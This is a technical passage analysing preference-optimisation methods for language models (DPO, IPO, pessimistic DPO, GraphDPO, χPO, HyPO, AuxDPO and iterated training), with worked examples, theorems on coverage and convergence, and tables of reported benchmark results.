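The margin keeps growing, but only logarithmically. Late in training, doubling the number of steps adds (log 2)/β to it, which is about 0.7 at β = 1 and 6.9 at β = 0.1. The table below uses the exact equation. At a learning rate of 0.01, t = 180 corresponds to 18,000 steps.

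| β | t at which the preferred response reaches 99% | Its probability at t = 180 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52 | above 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 22 | 99.99% |
| 1 | 51 | 99.7% |
| 2 | about 1,200 | 97% |
| 5 | about 190 million | 86% |
| 10 | about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ | 74% |

A very small β slows the start of training because β multiplies the gradient, and a large β slows the end. At β = 10, no run of realistic length would get near the limit, and the finished policy would still be fairly close to the reference model. It would be there because training stopped, although β might appear to be working as a KL penalty. The policy's position depends on the number of steps and the learning rate as much as on β. The choice of β can therefore matter a great deal in practice even though it has no effect on where DPO would end up, and a value tuned for one training schedule may be wrong for another.

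Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as one way to limit this overfitting, although it can break the equivalence between DPO and RLHF.

The formula holds for plain gradient descent. Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. A shrinking gradient slows Adam less than it slows plain gradient descent, so the margin can grow faster than logarithmically.

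### IPO on one pair, and an experiment on three

The IPO loss on a labelled pair does have a minimum, at h = 1/(2β). Azar and colleagues derive the corresponding policy for two responses when one always wins, the reference model is uniform, and both responses come equally often from the sampling distribution. Counting comparisons of a response with itself as ties, the average win rates are 3/4 and 1/4, and the preferred response gets a probability of

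σ(1/(2β)).

That is 99.3% at β = 0.1, 62% at β = 1 and 51% at β = 10. Here a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference, as intended, and further training makes no difference once the policy reaches that probability.

A finite answer can still be wrong, though. For the earlier example, in which people prefer one response 80% of the time, IPO's target margin with exact probabilities would be 0.3/β. This is an average over many labels, and no single label produces it. At β = 0.1, the target policy gives the better response a 95% probability, while a policy that fits its one label exactly gives it either 99.3% or 0.7%. IPO limits the damage from a misleading label but can't distinguish it from a correct one.

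Azar and colleagues compared DPO and IPO on three sampled labels that form a complete ranking: a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c. The policy was a softmax of three logits. They trained it with Adam for 18,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, drew batches of nine with replacement from the three labelled pairs, and repeated each run with ten seeds. For every value of β they tried, DPO converged to the policy that always produces a. IPO stayed close to the reference model when β was large and became more concentrated as β fell.

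The algebra predicts this result, and the experiment mainly confirms it. The ten seeds add little, because runs on such a small convex problem differ only in the order of the batches, and the confidence intervals were almost too narrow to see. "Every value of β" also needs qualifying. There is no minimum at any β, but the earlier table shows that a run of this length can reveal this only when β is not too large.

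Azar and colleagues use a second experiment in the same paper to show that DPO gives zero probability to a response that never wins, while IPO does not. But the dataset they print contains only two labels, a over b and b over a. Response c is in neither comparison, so its logit doesn't appear in either loss, and both losses have their minimum at the reference model. The result they report requires at least one comparison that c lost, so the printed dataset is probably a mistake. The general claim still follows from the DPO loss, which keeps decreasing as the probability of a response that only ever loses approaches zero.

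### IPO's conflicting targets

IPO has its own difficulty with consistent labels, which appears only when there are three or more responses. In the IPO loss, the target margin for every labelled pair is m = 1/(2β). If the data contain only the pairs a over b and b over c, the policy can reach zero loss by putting a ahead of b by m and b ahead of c by m, which puts a ahead of c by 2m.

Now add the label a over c. It agrees with everything already in the data, and one would expect it to leave a's lead over c alone or increase it. But the loss prescribes a margin of m for this pair as well, when the other two labels have already put it at 2m. All three targets can't hold at once. By symmetry the gap between neighbours is the same on both sides; call it g. The loss is

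2(g − m)² + (2g − m)²,

which is smallest at g = 2m/3. The total spread between a and c falls from 2m to 4m/3. With a uniform reference model and β = 1, the policy moves from 51%, 31% and 19% for the three responses to 45%, 32% and 23%. A correct label has made the best response less likely.

Fisch and colleagues prove the general version. For n responses in a strict ranking, labels on neighbouring pairs alone give a spread of (n − 1)·m between the best and the worst. Labels on all the pairs give

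2·(n − 1)·m/n.

(Their formulas have 1/τ where m appears here, so their τ equals 2β here.) The chain's spread grows without limit as the ranking gets longer, while the full set's spread never exceeds 2m. With ten responses and β = 1, the chain makes the best response 90 times as likely as the worst, relative to the reference model, and the full set of 45 labels makes it 2.5 times as likely.

Fisch and colleagues read this as a flaw in how IPO handles additional evidence. However, the full set of labels takes IPO exactly to the target policy from the previous section, while the chain makes the spread between the best and the worst response n/2 times too large. When a ranking of n responses holds with certainty and all of them are equally common, the average win rates of the best and the worst differ by (n − 1)/n. IPO's target spread is this difference divided by β, and so equals 2·(n − 1)·m/n.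 The chain compares only neighbours, which violates the derivation's assumption that responses are sampled independently.

The extra label corrects an error that the missing label had caused. This defends IPO's objective more than its use as a training method, because developers rarely label every pair. A knockout tournament with four candidates, for example, labels only three of the six possible pairs. These three targets don't conflict, and the winner ends up 2m ahead of the candidate that lost to the runner-up. If all six pairs were labelled, the target gap between the top and bottom candidates would be only 1.5m. Two developers whose labels all agree with the same ranking can therefore get different policies from IPO because they labelled different pairs. The targets can't conflict when each prompt has only one pair.

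### Repairs tested on the same example

Several proposals would give DPO a finite minimum or use the whole ranking. The three-response example is a convenient test of them. A good fix should have a finite minimum on the chain, and adding the correct label a over c should not move a and c closer together. The table gives the probabilities of a, b and c at the minimum of each loss, with a uniform reference model and β = 1.

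| Loss | Chain only | With a over c added |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | no minimum | no minimum |
| IPO | 51%, 31%, 19% | 45%, 32%, 23% |
| DPO with a KL penalty, γ = 1 | 52%, 32%, 16% | 53%, 32%, 15% |
| Regression on a regularised reward | 68%, 24%, 8% | 72%, 21%, 6% |
| DPO with soft labels of 90% | 89%, 10%, 1% | 81%, 16%, 3% |
| Graph loss without a penalty | no minimum | no minimum |

#### A KL penalty

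The KL penalty in the third row comes from pessimistic DPO, a method by Fisch and colleagues that adds γ·KL(π_ref ‖ π) to the DPO loss. This penalty goes to infinity if the policy gives zero probability to any response that the reference model can produce, so it prevents the policy from dropping such a response altogether. The RLHF objective uses KL(π ‖ π_ref), with the models in the opposite order, which stays finite when the policy drops a response. The name comes from the result that, among all the rewards that explain the labels almost as well as the best fit does, the method optimises for the one under which the policy improves least on the reference model.

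For a single pair, they approximate the penalty using the two responses in the data and hold the preferred response's probability fixed. The best margin is then (1/β)·log(β/γ − 1), which they note is a constant target like IPO's. At β = 1 and γ = 0.01 it is about 4.6, or odds of 99 to 1, so with a weak penalty the best margin is finite but still large.

With three responses, this loss behaves differently from IPO. When the margin of a over c goes past its target, IPO's squared loss pulls it back with a force that grows with the distance, while the DPO part of this loss never pulls a and c together. Fisch and colleagues computed the solutions for four values of β and six values of β/γ, with and without the third label. They saw clear changes for IPO and none for pessimistic DPO. The table shows a similar result, with the extra label moving a only from 52% to 53%. With a much weaker penalty,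 the shift is slightly in the wrong direction, from 98.7% to 98.1% at γ = 0.01, because averaging over three pairs reduces the weight of the two closest comparisons.

An earlier method, MPO, has a similar penalty. In *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) argue that neither DPO nor IPO really regularises the policy, since both control only the ratio of the two probabilities in a pair. MPO trains the policy to imitate the fine-tuning data while maximising π(y_w)/(π(y_w) + π(y_l)), the preferred response's share of the pair's probability. If the reference model matches the fine-tuning data, the imitation term equals KL(π_ref ‖ π) up to a constant, and the developer doesn't need to keep the reference model in memory. On a single pair whose two responses are equally common in the fine-tuning data, the preferred response ends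 up with 71% of the probability when the weight on imitation is 1 and 95% when it is 0.1.

#### An explicit reward model

Reward distillation, also from Fisch and colleagues, replaces the labels with the scores of a reward model r. The loss is

(r(y₁) − r(y₂) − β·h)²,

so the policy learns to reproduce differences in reward. If r is finite and the pairs cover all the responses, the minimum is the solution of the RLHF objective for that reward. The targets can't conflict, because the difference between a and c is always the sum of the differences between a and b and between b and c. For a fixed reward model, adding the third pair therefore has no effect on the policy.

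IPO is a special case here, up to the scale of β. Fisch and colleagues observe that it corresponds to a reward of 1 for the winner of each pair and 0 for the loser. In the example, b would have a reward of 0 when compared with a and 1 when compared with c. The conflict arises because no single reward function can assign b both values.

But developers also have to fit the reward model, usually to the same labels. If it had a separate, unconstrained score for every response, its loss would have no minimum, just like DPO's. Regularising the reward model helps, and Azar and colleagues suggest that this explains why RLHF is often more robust than the theory would predict. In practice the reward model underfits and its scores stay finite, so the policy stays near the reference model. DPO lacks this protection because it skips the reward model.

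In the regression (fourth row of the table), the reward model has one score r per response and is fitted by minimising the summed Bradley-Terry loss plus r²/8 for each score. The third label raises the reward gap between neighbours from 1.04 to 1.23 and a's probability from 68% to 72%, which is the desired response to a label that confirms the ranking. But the size of the gap depends on the penalty, so the developer still chooses how much confidence to place in one label. Fisch and colleagues also train against a set of reward models, using the least favourable one. They caution that too small a set may contain no good reward model and that too large a set keeps the policy almost identical to the reference model. They tested these variants in summarisation experiments on labels with a built-in length bias.

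#### Soft labels

A soft label replaces the certain win with a probability, such as 90%. The DPO loss for the pair becomes

−0.9·log σ(β·h) − 0.1·log σ(−β·h),

and its minimum is at h = (log 9)/β, or about 2.2/β. β now affects the destination again. The idea is common in work on reward models; Fisch and colleagues mention a method by Zhu and colleagues that uses a partly trained model to soften the labels.

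If every pair gets the same soft label, IPO's conflict returns. In a Bradley-Terry model, if a beats b 90% of the time and b beats c 90% of the time, then a beats c 98.8% of the time, so a label of 90% on that last pair pulls a and c together. In the table, a falls from 89% to 81%. Labeling a over c at 98.8% removes the conflict, but to know that number the developer needs either many labels on the pair or a model of how strong the preferences are. At that point, soft labels amount to another way of using a reward model. Collecting several labels per pair is more direct, and it gives a finite minimum whenever at least one annotator disagrees.

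#### Losses over a whole ranking

List losses use all the responses to a prompt at once. They generally rely on the Plackett-Luce model, an extension of Bradley-Terry to rankings: someone picks the best response from the full list, then the best of those left, and so on, each time with probabilities proportional to the exponential of the scores. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, extend this idea to graphs. Their method, GraphDPO, draws an arrow from each response to every response that ranks below it and leaves out arrows between ties. With s_i = β·log(π_i/π_ref,i), the loss for response i is

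−s_i + log Σ_k exp(s_k),

where the sum runs over i and everything below it. This is minus the log-probability of picking i from that set. The full loss averages these terms over all responses that have something below them. With two responses it is the DPO loss, and with a strict ranking it is the Plackett-Luce likelihood up to a constant factor.

The arrows include those implied by transitivity, so a ranking of a, b and c always contributes the comparison of a with c. There are no fixed margins that could conflict. Adding the same KL penalty as in the third row of the table gives 56% for a with the full graph and 52% with the chain alone.

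Without a penalty, the loss has no minimum, as in DPO. Liu and colleagues prove that if the loss for response i is at most ε < log 2, the score of i must exceed the score of every response below it by at least −log(e^ε − 1). This bound is 4.6 at ε = 0.01 and grows without limit as ε goes to zero. Their training objective includes a KL term, but its weight decays to zero during training, and they acknowledge that the trained model approaches the unregularised solution. The graph organises the comparisons better, but the method still relies on the training schedule to limit the score gaps.

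They also suggest fractional arrows for uncertain comparisons but don't test them. These would not behave like soft labels. Multiplying exp(s_j) by a weight w inside the sum is the same as lowering s_j by log(1/w). For a single pair, the loss becomes log(1 + w·e^(s_j − s_i)), which still falls to zero only as the gap s_i − s_j goes to infinity.

GraphDPO did well in experiments by Liu and colleagues, who trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on eight responses per prompt. They sampled the responses from the model during training and scored them with automatic checks. The table compares GraphDPO with DPO trained on the best and worst of the eight, and with PRO, a list loss that requires a strict ranking. The benchmarks are GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and APPS (programming). The GraphDPO figures are for the version that uses no reference solutions.

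| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 87.1% | 82.7% | 68.4% |
| PRO | 88.8% | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| GraphDPO | 92.4% | 87.4% | 72.9% |

Transitivity probably doesn't explain these gains. Answers in the two mathematics benchmarks are either right or wrong, so their graphs have only two levels, too few for a chain in which a beats b and b beats c. Only APPS, which scores programs by the share of tests they pass, allows more levels. When Liu and colleagues sampled the untrained model on 400 APPS prompts, the responses formed three or more levels for only 17.8% of the prompts. Yet GraphDPO's lead over DPO is no larger on APPS (4.6 points) than on GSM8K (5.4) or MATH-500 (4.7).

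GraphDPO's lead over PRO more likely comes from how the two methods treat ties. With two responses per prompt, there is at most one preference between them, so the methods differ only in that PRO puts tied responses in an arbitrary order. In a comparison with one seed on GSM8K, GraphDPO already led by 2.1 points with two responses, more than half of its 3.7-point lead with eight.

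## Theory: which responses were compared, and how fast training converges

So far we have mostly assumed that every response appears in some comparison. Real datasets omit almost all possible responses, because a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of 100 tokens.

### Responses that nobody compared

The DPO and IPO losses depend on the policy only through the probability ratios of compared responses. Suppose a prompt has three responses and annotators compare only the first two. The policies (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and (0.02, 0.01, 0.97) both make response 1 twice as likely as response 2, so they have the same DPO and IPO losses for any β and any reference model. If the reference model is uniform and annotators prefer response 1 two thirds of the time, both policies exactly minimize the DPO loss at β = 1 and the IPO loss at β ≈ 0.24.

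In an appendix, Azar and colleagues find that IPO has infinitely many minima in this case. Their uniqueness theorem rules this out by assuming that the sampling distribution covers the same responses as the reference model. The RLHF objective does distinguish the two policies. Their KL divergences from the uniform reference are 0.20 and 0.94, and the reward of response 3 counts almost ten times as much for the second policy as for the first.

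Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that a policy that minimizes the DPO loss still does so after the probabilities of all the compared responses are multiplied by a common factor and the remaining probability is spread over the other responses in any way.

With only one label per pair, the loss constrains the policy even less. Fisch and colleagues prove that when the pairs are disjoint and each response has its own parameter, the DPO loss reaches its lower limit if the total probability of the rejected responses goes to zero and every preferred response keeps some probability, however small. A policy could put 99.9999% of its probability on text that never appears in the dataset and still have a loss close to zero, as long as the rejected responses were far less likely than the preferred ones. Both results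 hold without cyclic preferences, and labelling the same pairs again would not stop the policy from moving probability to other responses.

The loss permits these policies, but training might not reach them. If each response in the three-response example has its own logit and gradient descent starts from the uniform reference, the logit of response 3 never moves, and the other two move by equal amounts in opposite directions. Training ends with probabilities of 45%, 23% and 32% for responses 1, 2 and 3. This policy is reasonable, but many others also minimise the loss, and training reached this one because of the starting point and the optimiser.

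Language models compute the probabilities of all responses from shared parameters, not from a separate logit for each response. Kim and colleagues took one gradient step on a single pair and found that the probability of a response similar in meaning to the preferred one rose noticeably, while the probabilities of unrelated responses hardly changed. Sharing parameters lets a model learn from a tiny fraction of the possible comparisons, but it can also shift probability to the wrong responses.

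Suppose the logits of three responses are 0, θ and 2θ, with θ = 0 at the start, and people prefer response 2 to response 1 88% of the time. At β = 1, DPO now has a single minimum, at θ = 2, where the probabilities are 1.6%, 11.7% and 86.7%. Response 2 has lost most of its probability to response 3, which nobody compared. This is an improvement if response 3 has more of whatever made response 2 better, and a failure otherwise. Researchers often find that preferred responses have become less probable in trained models. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) use a linear policy of this kind to argue that this can be desirable when the data omit the best response.

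### How much coverage the guarantees need

Coverage is how well the sampled responses represent those a trained policy might produce. Song and colleagues define global coverage as a constant C such that π(y|x) ≤ C·π_ref(y|x) for every prompt, response and policy under consideration. They assume that the compared responses come from the reference model and that preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model with bounded rewards, which rules out cyclic preferences.

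DPO has learned the reward accurately on average if the squared difference between the true reward and the reward that the policy implies, averaged over responses from the reference model, is at most ε. With global coverage, a policy that meets this condition scores within a constant multiple of C·√ε of the best possible score on the RLHF objective. Without global coverage, a policy can meet the condition and still score minus infinity.

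The counterexample has three responses, and the reference model produces only the first two. A policy that understates both of their rewards by √ε gives them e^(−√ε/β) times their ideal probabilities and gives the remaining probability to response 3. At β = 0.1, an understatement of 0.01 moves 9.5% of the probability to response 3. The margin between responses 1 and 2 is still exactly right, but the KL penalty becomes infinite because the reference model never produces response 3. IPO fails in the same way.

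In practice the penalty would be finite, because a softmax gives every text some probability. The guarantee still wouldn't be useful, because if the class contains every possible policy, C is at least as large as the number of possible responses. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) point out in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that the counterexample shows only that a bad policy satisfies the accuracy condition, not that DPO would ever return it.

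Online RLHF, which samples from the policy during training, needs less coverage. If the learned reward always lies between −R′ and R′, the KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference model is at most 2R′/β. The data then need to cover only policies within that limit, and the coverage constant for this smaller set replaces C in the bound. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would also fail on their counterexample if the learned reward for response 3 could grow without limit, but they consider this unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. RLHF's advantage in these theorems comes from bounded rewards and a KL penalty measured on the policy's own samples.

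HyPO, also from Song and colleagues, adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss and estimates that penalty from fresh, unlabelled samples. They compared HyPO with DPO on summarisation, using Pythia models and three seeds, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
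| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The theory predicts the lower KL divergence. HyPO's win rate was still below those published for PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, aim for a guarantee that needs still less coverage, where the amount of data required to compete with any given policy depends only on how well the data cover that policy. They argue that a KL penalty is too weak for this, because a response with an overestimated reward can gain a great deal of probability. Their method, χPO, adds a χ² penalty, which grows with the square of π/π_ref. In the DPO loss, this replaces log(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref).

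Suppose the reference model produces a response once in a million samples, and that response's estimated reward is too high by 1 while all other responses have a reward of 0. At β = 0.1, the KL-regularised solution raises the response's probability about 22,000-fold, to roughly 2%, while the χPO solution raises it about ninefold. χPO also assigns different losses to the two policies from the three-response example, although a single comparison still can't determine all three probabilities.

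| Policies that the data must cover | Method with a guarantee |
|---|---|
| every policy in the class | DPO |
| policies within a fixed KL divergence of the reference model | online RLHF with bounded rewards |
| only the policy to compete with | χPO |

The guarantee in the last row depends on the Bradley-Terry assumption. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can achieve such a guarantee for general preferences, where the goal is a policy that no other policy beats. They also show that adding an imitation term to DPO, as in the pessimistic method of Fisch and colleagues, doesn't achieve the guarantee unless the policy class is convex, and the policy classes of language models are not.

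### The shape of the loss

*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) analyses DPO, IPO and several related losses with one theorem. The paper varies the loss function, the policy that normalises the log-probabilities (the reference model in DPO and IPO, a uniform policy in some other methods), and the distribution of sampled responses. The theorem bounds KL(π* ‖ π), the divergence of a benchmark policy π* from the trained policy π. The bound shrinks as training brings the loss closer to its minimum, as the data cover π* better, and as the curvature of the loss increases.

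Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when a margin moves away from its best value. With low curvature, a policy can be far from the benchmark and have almost the same loss. IPO's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, while the curvature of DPO's logistic loss falls exponentially as the margin grows. Taken with respect to β·h, the logistic loss's curvature is 0.25 at β·h = 0 and about 0.00005 at β·h = 10. The theorem therefore gives the squared loss a better bound when margins are large.

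This comparison assumes that all log-probabilities are bounded, which excludes the counterexample of Song and colleagues and limits how flat the logistic loss can become. It also assumes that the data cover π*. The strongest assumption is realisability, which means that a single policy in the class has the best margin for every pair at once. For the logistic loss this amounts to Bradley-Terry preferences, while for the squared loss the preference probabilities must be linear in the reward difference. Agarwal and colleagues accept that the linear model is less realistic.

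The same preferences rarely satisfy both versions. If A beats B and B beats C 70% of the time each, A must beat C 84% of the time under Bradley-Terry and 90% of the time under the linear model. Both versions also fail when a ranking of three responses holds with certainty, a case that also gives IPO conflicting targets. Agarwal and colleagues extend the theorem to approximate realisability, but the two losses still have different benchmarks. The theorem explains why the logistic loss can be harder to optimise accurately, but it doesn't show that IPO's benchmark is the better policy.

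The normalising policy doesn't appear in the bound, but it determines the benchmark policy, π*. Under Bradley-Terry preferences and the logistic loss, π* is the RLHF solution if the normalising policy is the reference model. If the normalising policy is uniform, π* is proportional to the exponential of the scaled reward, so it doesn't depend on the reference model.

Agarwal and colleagues tested all four combinations on summarisation with a 770-million-parameter T5 model. They tried β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 for each, and had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare the summaries with those of the initial model. The logistic versions peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed. The squared versions improved about as quickly and stayed near their peak. With the squared loss, normalising by the reference model was slightly but consistently better.

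At the end of training, the average margin was about 73 under DPO and 4.7 under the squared loss with the same normalisation. The reported curvatures with respect to β·h were 0.00066 for DPO and 2.0 for the squared loss. With respect to the margin itself, the gap is even wider, at roughly 0.000007 against 0.5. But curvature may not have caused the collapse. The logistic loss was so flat because the margins had already grown very large, as they tend to when each pair has one label and the loss has no finite minimum.

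### How sampling affects the speed of training

Under Bradley-Terry preferences, the sampling distribution affects how quickly DPO training reaches its minimum, but not where that minimum is. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025, *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*) prove convergence rates for a finite set of responses, each with its own free logit, assuming rewards between 0 and 1 and exact gradients. They measure the error for a pair as the difference between its true reward gap and β times its margin.

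The analysis covers three ways of choosing which pairs of responses to compare. The first samples both responses uniformly. The second mixes uniform pairs with pairs in which one response tends to have a high reward and the other a low one. Developers can't use this second method directly because it requires the true rewards. The third replaces the true rewards with those the current policy implies, β·log(π/π_ref). After T steps, the error is at most 0.588^T for the first method, 0.5^(2^T − 1) for the second and 0.611^(2^T − 1) for the third.

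| Steps | Uniform | Guided by the true reward | Guided by the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

Uniform sampling needs 29 steps to guarantee the accuracy that the policy-guided sampler guarantees after five. Uniform sampling converges linearly, meaning each step multiplies the error by a roughly constant factor. The guided samplers converge quadratically, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each step.

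The difference comes from the logistic function, which is steepest at zero. An error in the reward gap of an evenly matched pair changes the predicted preference probability more than the same error in a lopsided pair, so gradient descent corrects it faster. With uniform sampling, no single learning rate suits all the pairs. The guided samplers choose lopsided pairs more often, in inverse proportion to the slope of the logistic function. All errors then shrink at the same rate, and with a suitable learning rate, one step leaves only a remainder proportional to their squares. Shi and colleagues also prove that uniform sampling can't do better than linear convergence for three responses with rewards of 0, 1/3 and 1.

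These rates don't depend on β, because the learning rate in the theorems is proportional to 1/β². The theorems assume exact preference probabilities, so the rates don't apply to data with one label per pair.

Gradient noise removes much of the guided samplers' advantage. Shi and colleagues prove that when gradients contain random errors of scale s, with s below 1/576, the guided samplers reach a typical error of at most 14·s after about log(1/s) steps. The policy-guided version must reject some pairs with very large implied reward gaps. Shi and colleagues do not prove a matching guarantee for uniform sampling, or that it does worse. In their simulations, both guided samplers beat uniform sampling with exact and with noisy gradients.

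Sampling uniformly from all possible texts is impossible, so for language models the paper replaces the uniform distribution with a distribution over plausible responses and approximates the guided sampler by mixing the logits of models. It reports improvements over ordinary DPO of 7.4% on the Safe-RLHF dataset and 5.4% on Iterative-Prompt, using the same amount of computation.

Kim and colleagues study the quality of the sampled responses in a simpler model. Each prompt is a vector, each response is a number, and the policy is a normal distribution whose mean should match the correct answer. They compare pairs of ordinary samples with pairs in which one response is the best of K samples. Let d be the distance from the policy's mean to the correct answer, in standard deviations. When K is large, the best sample lies close to the correct answer, and the curvature of the loss is about (1 +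 d²)/2 times the curvature for ordinary pairs.

At d = 3, this makes the curvature five times as large, which helps training. Near the correct answer, the factor falls below one, so choosing the best of many samples helps most early in training. Kim and colleagues also prove that DPO converges to the correct answer in this model if it repeatedly updates its reference model and every round of data covers all responses.

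They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. Replacing the preferred responses with the best of the model's own samples, as scored by a reward model, gave a 52.7% win rate against ordinary DPO. After a second round, starting from the improved model, the win rate rose to 58.6%. The second round also involved more training, so better responses may explain only part of that gain.

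### When the model cannot express the reward

Even unlimited comparisons of every pair may not be enough if no policy in the class can represent the true reward. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO is then a misspecified estimator, which finds the closest reward the class can express. Closeness here means a small divergence between the true and implied preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

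The example has three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1, a uniform reference model, and a single parameter θ. The policy's probabilities are proportional to (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1), so making response 1 more likely always makes response 2 less likely. Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. At β = 1, the solutions are as follows.

| Solution | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
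| Reference model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| Best policy in the class for the RLHF objective | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| DPO, almost only responses 1 and 3 compared | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |

In the last row, DPO correctly learns that response 1 beats response 3. It can do this only by raising θ, which lowers the probability of the best response and leaves the policy worse than the reference model. If the other two pairs are equally common, this happens whenever comparisons of responses 1 and 3 make up more than about 65% of the data. It happens even though the preferences are strongly transitive, every pair can appear, and the optimisation is exact.

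Global coverage holds here with C = 3, so Gopalan and colleagues conclude that this coverage isn't sufficient for DPO. This doesn't contradict Song and colleagues' theorem, which also assumes that the policy's implied reward is accurate. In this example, no policy in the class meets that assumption.

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which gives each response in the dataset an extra, adjustable reward term. A penalty restricts these terms to changes in reward that would not affect the RLHF solution near the reference model. In the example, AuxDPO can match every preference probability exactly at θ = −1/(2β) by adding the same amount to the rewards of responses 1 and 2. This θ is the RLHF solution when β is large, but at β = 1 it gives response 2 a probability of only 51%, compared with 66% under the best policy in the class.

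After training on UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B reached 39.3% accuracy with AuxDPO, 31.7% with IPO and 27.1% with DPO on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. The untrained baseline reached 25.4%. These results fit the explanation that misspecification caused DPO's lower score, but don't establish it.

There is some reason to doubt this, because a dataset usually has far fewer pairs than the model has parameters, as Gopalan and colleagues themselves note. Such a model may be able to fit every label, as Fisch and colleagues argue, even though it can't represent every distribution over all possible texts. The problem would then be that many policies fit the labels equally well, not that the model has to compromise between pairs. The two problems can also occur together. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that when the policy class doesn't contain the optimum,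 the objective can be flat or have several best solutions that are far apart. The policy that best fits the preferences may then be far from the policy in the class that is closest to the target.

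## Theory and simulation: repeated rounds of training on the model's own responses

Developers often train in rounds. The current model writes new responses, people or another model compare them, and training on those comparisons produces the next model. Some developers also replace the reference model with a more recent version of the policy. Chen and colleagues note that widely used open-source tools support this. Because each round builds on the last, a policy that is close to its target after one round can be far from it after twenty.

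### The loop and its two settings

Chen and colleagues describe the loop with two numbers between 0 and 1. The setting α controls how far the reference model follows the current policy, and λ is the share of compared responses that come from the current policy. In round t, the reference model and the sampling distribution are

reference_t ∝ π_t^α · π_ref^(1−α)

μ_t = λ·π_t + (1−λ)·π_0

Here π_ref is the original reference model and π_0 is a fixed source of responses, such as an older model. With α = 0 the reference model never changes, and with α = 1 each new policy becomes the next reference model.

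The analysis assumes that the preference probabilities are known exactly and that every round trains all the way to the minimum of the IPO loss. Putting the two mixtures into IPO's one-round target gives the update rule:

π_{t+1}(i) ∝ π_t(i)^α · π_ref(i)^(1−α) · exp(w_i(μ_t)/β)

where w_i(μ_t) is the average win rate of response i against opponents from μ_t.

Suppose there are two responses, people prefer the first 80% of the time, β = 1, and the original reference model gives each response a probability of 50%. The average win rates then differ by 0.3 whatever μ_t is, so λ has no effect. Each round multiplies the current log-odds of the first response by α and adds 0.3.

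| α | After 1 round | After 20 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 65% | 65% |
| 0.9 | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 1 | 57% | 99.75% | 100% |

With α below 1, the log-odds approach 0.3/(β·(1−α)). That is the log-odds a single round would give with β·(1−α) in place of β. The same substitution works for any number of responses: if the loop settles, it settles on a policy with

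π(i) ∝ π_ref(i)·exp(w_i(μ)/(β·(1−α)))

where μ is the sampling distribution at that point. A developer who sets β = 1 and α = 0.9 therefore ends up with the regularisation of β = 0.1. With α = 1 the pull towards the original model disappears in the long run. In the example, 20 rounds at β = 1 give the same policy as one round at β = 0.05.

### Collapse under strongly transitive preferences

Chen and colleagues prove that this concentration is general when preferences are strongly transitive and each response does strictly better than the next one in the ranking against at least one opponent. If α = 1 and some samples keep coming from the fixed source, the policy converges to always giving the top response, and its entropy eventually falls in every round. Strong transitivity gives a higher-ranked response a higher average win rate under every sampling distribution, so its lead over the next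 response grows in every round. The fixed source keeps the top response's gain from shrinking to zero.

If α is below 1, exact certainty is impossible, because the log-odds between neighbours in the ranking stay bounded. The policy can still come very close. Chen and colleagues' bound says that, after enough rounds, the top response has a probability of at least

1 − 1/(exp(λ·δ/(2β·(1−α))) − 1)

where δ is (1−λ) times the smallest gap between neighbouring responses' average win rates against π_0. A small β or an α close to 1 pushes this towards certainty.

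The bound leaves out the log-odds of the original reference model, which the proof drops in its last step, so it holds only if that model is uniform or already ranks the responses correctly. In the two-response example with α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the bound gives the preferred response a probability of at least 97.6%. But the log-odds converge to 30 plus those of the reference model, so if the reference model's log-odds are −30, the limit is 50%. Log-odds that low are plausible for long texts, since a difference of 0.3 per token over 100 tokens is enough. Chen and colleagues argue that a more diverse reference model can't fundamentally prevent concentration because repeated rounds dilute its influence. Repeated rounds do dilute the influence of the starting policy, which is multiplied by α each round. But the update adds the fixed reference model back in every round, so for α below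 1 its full weight remains in the limit.

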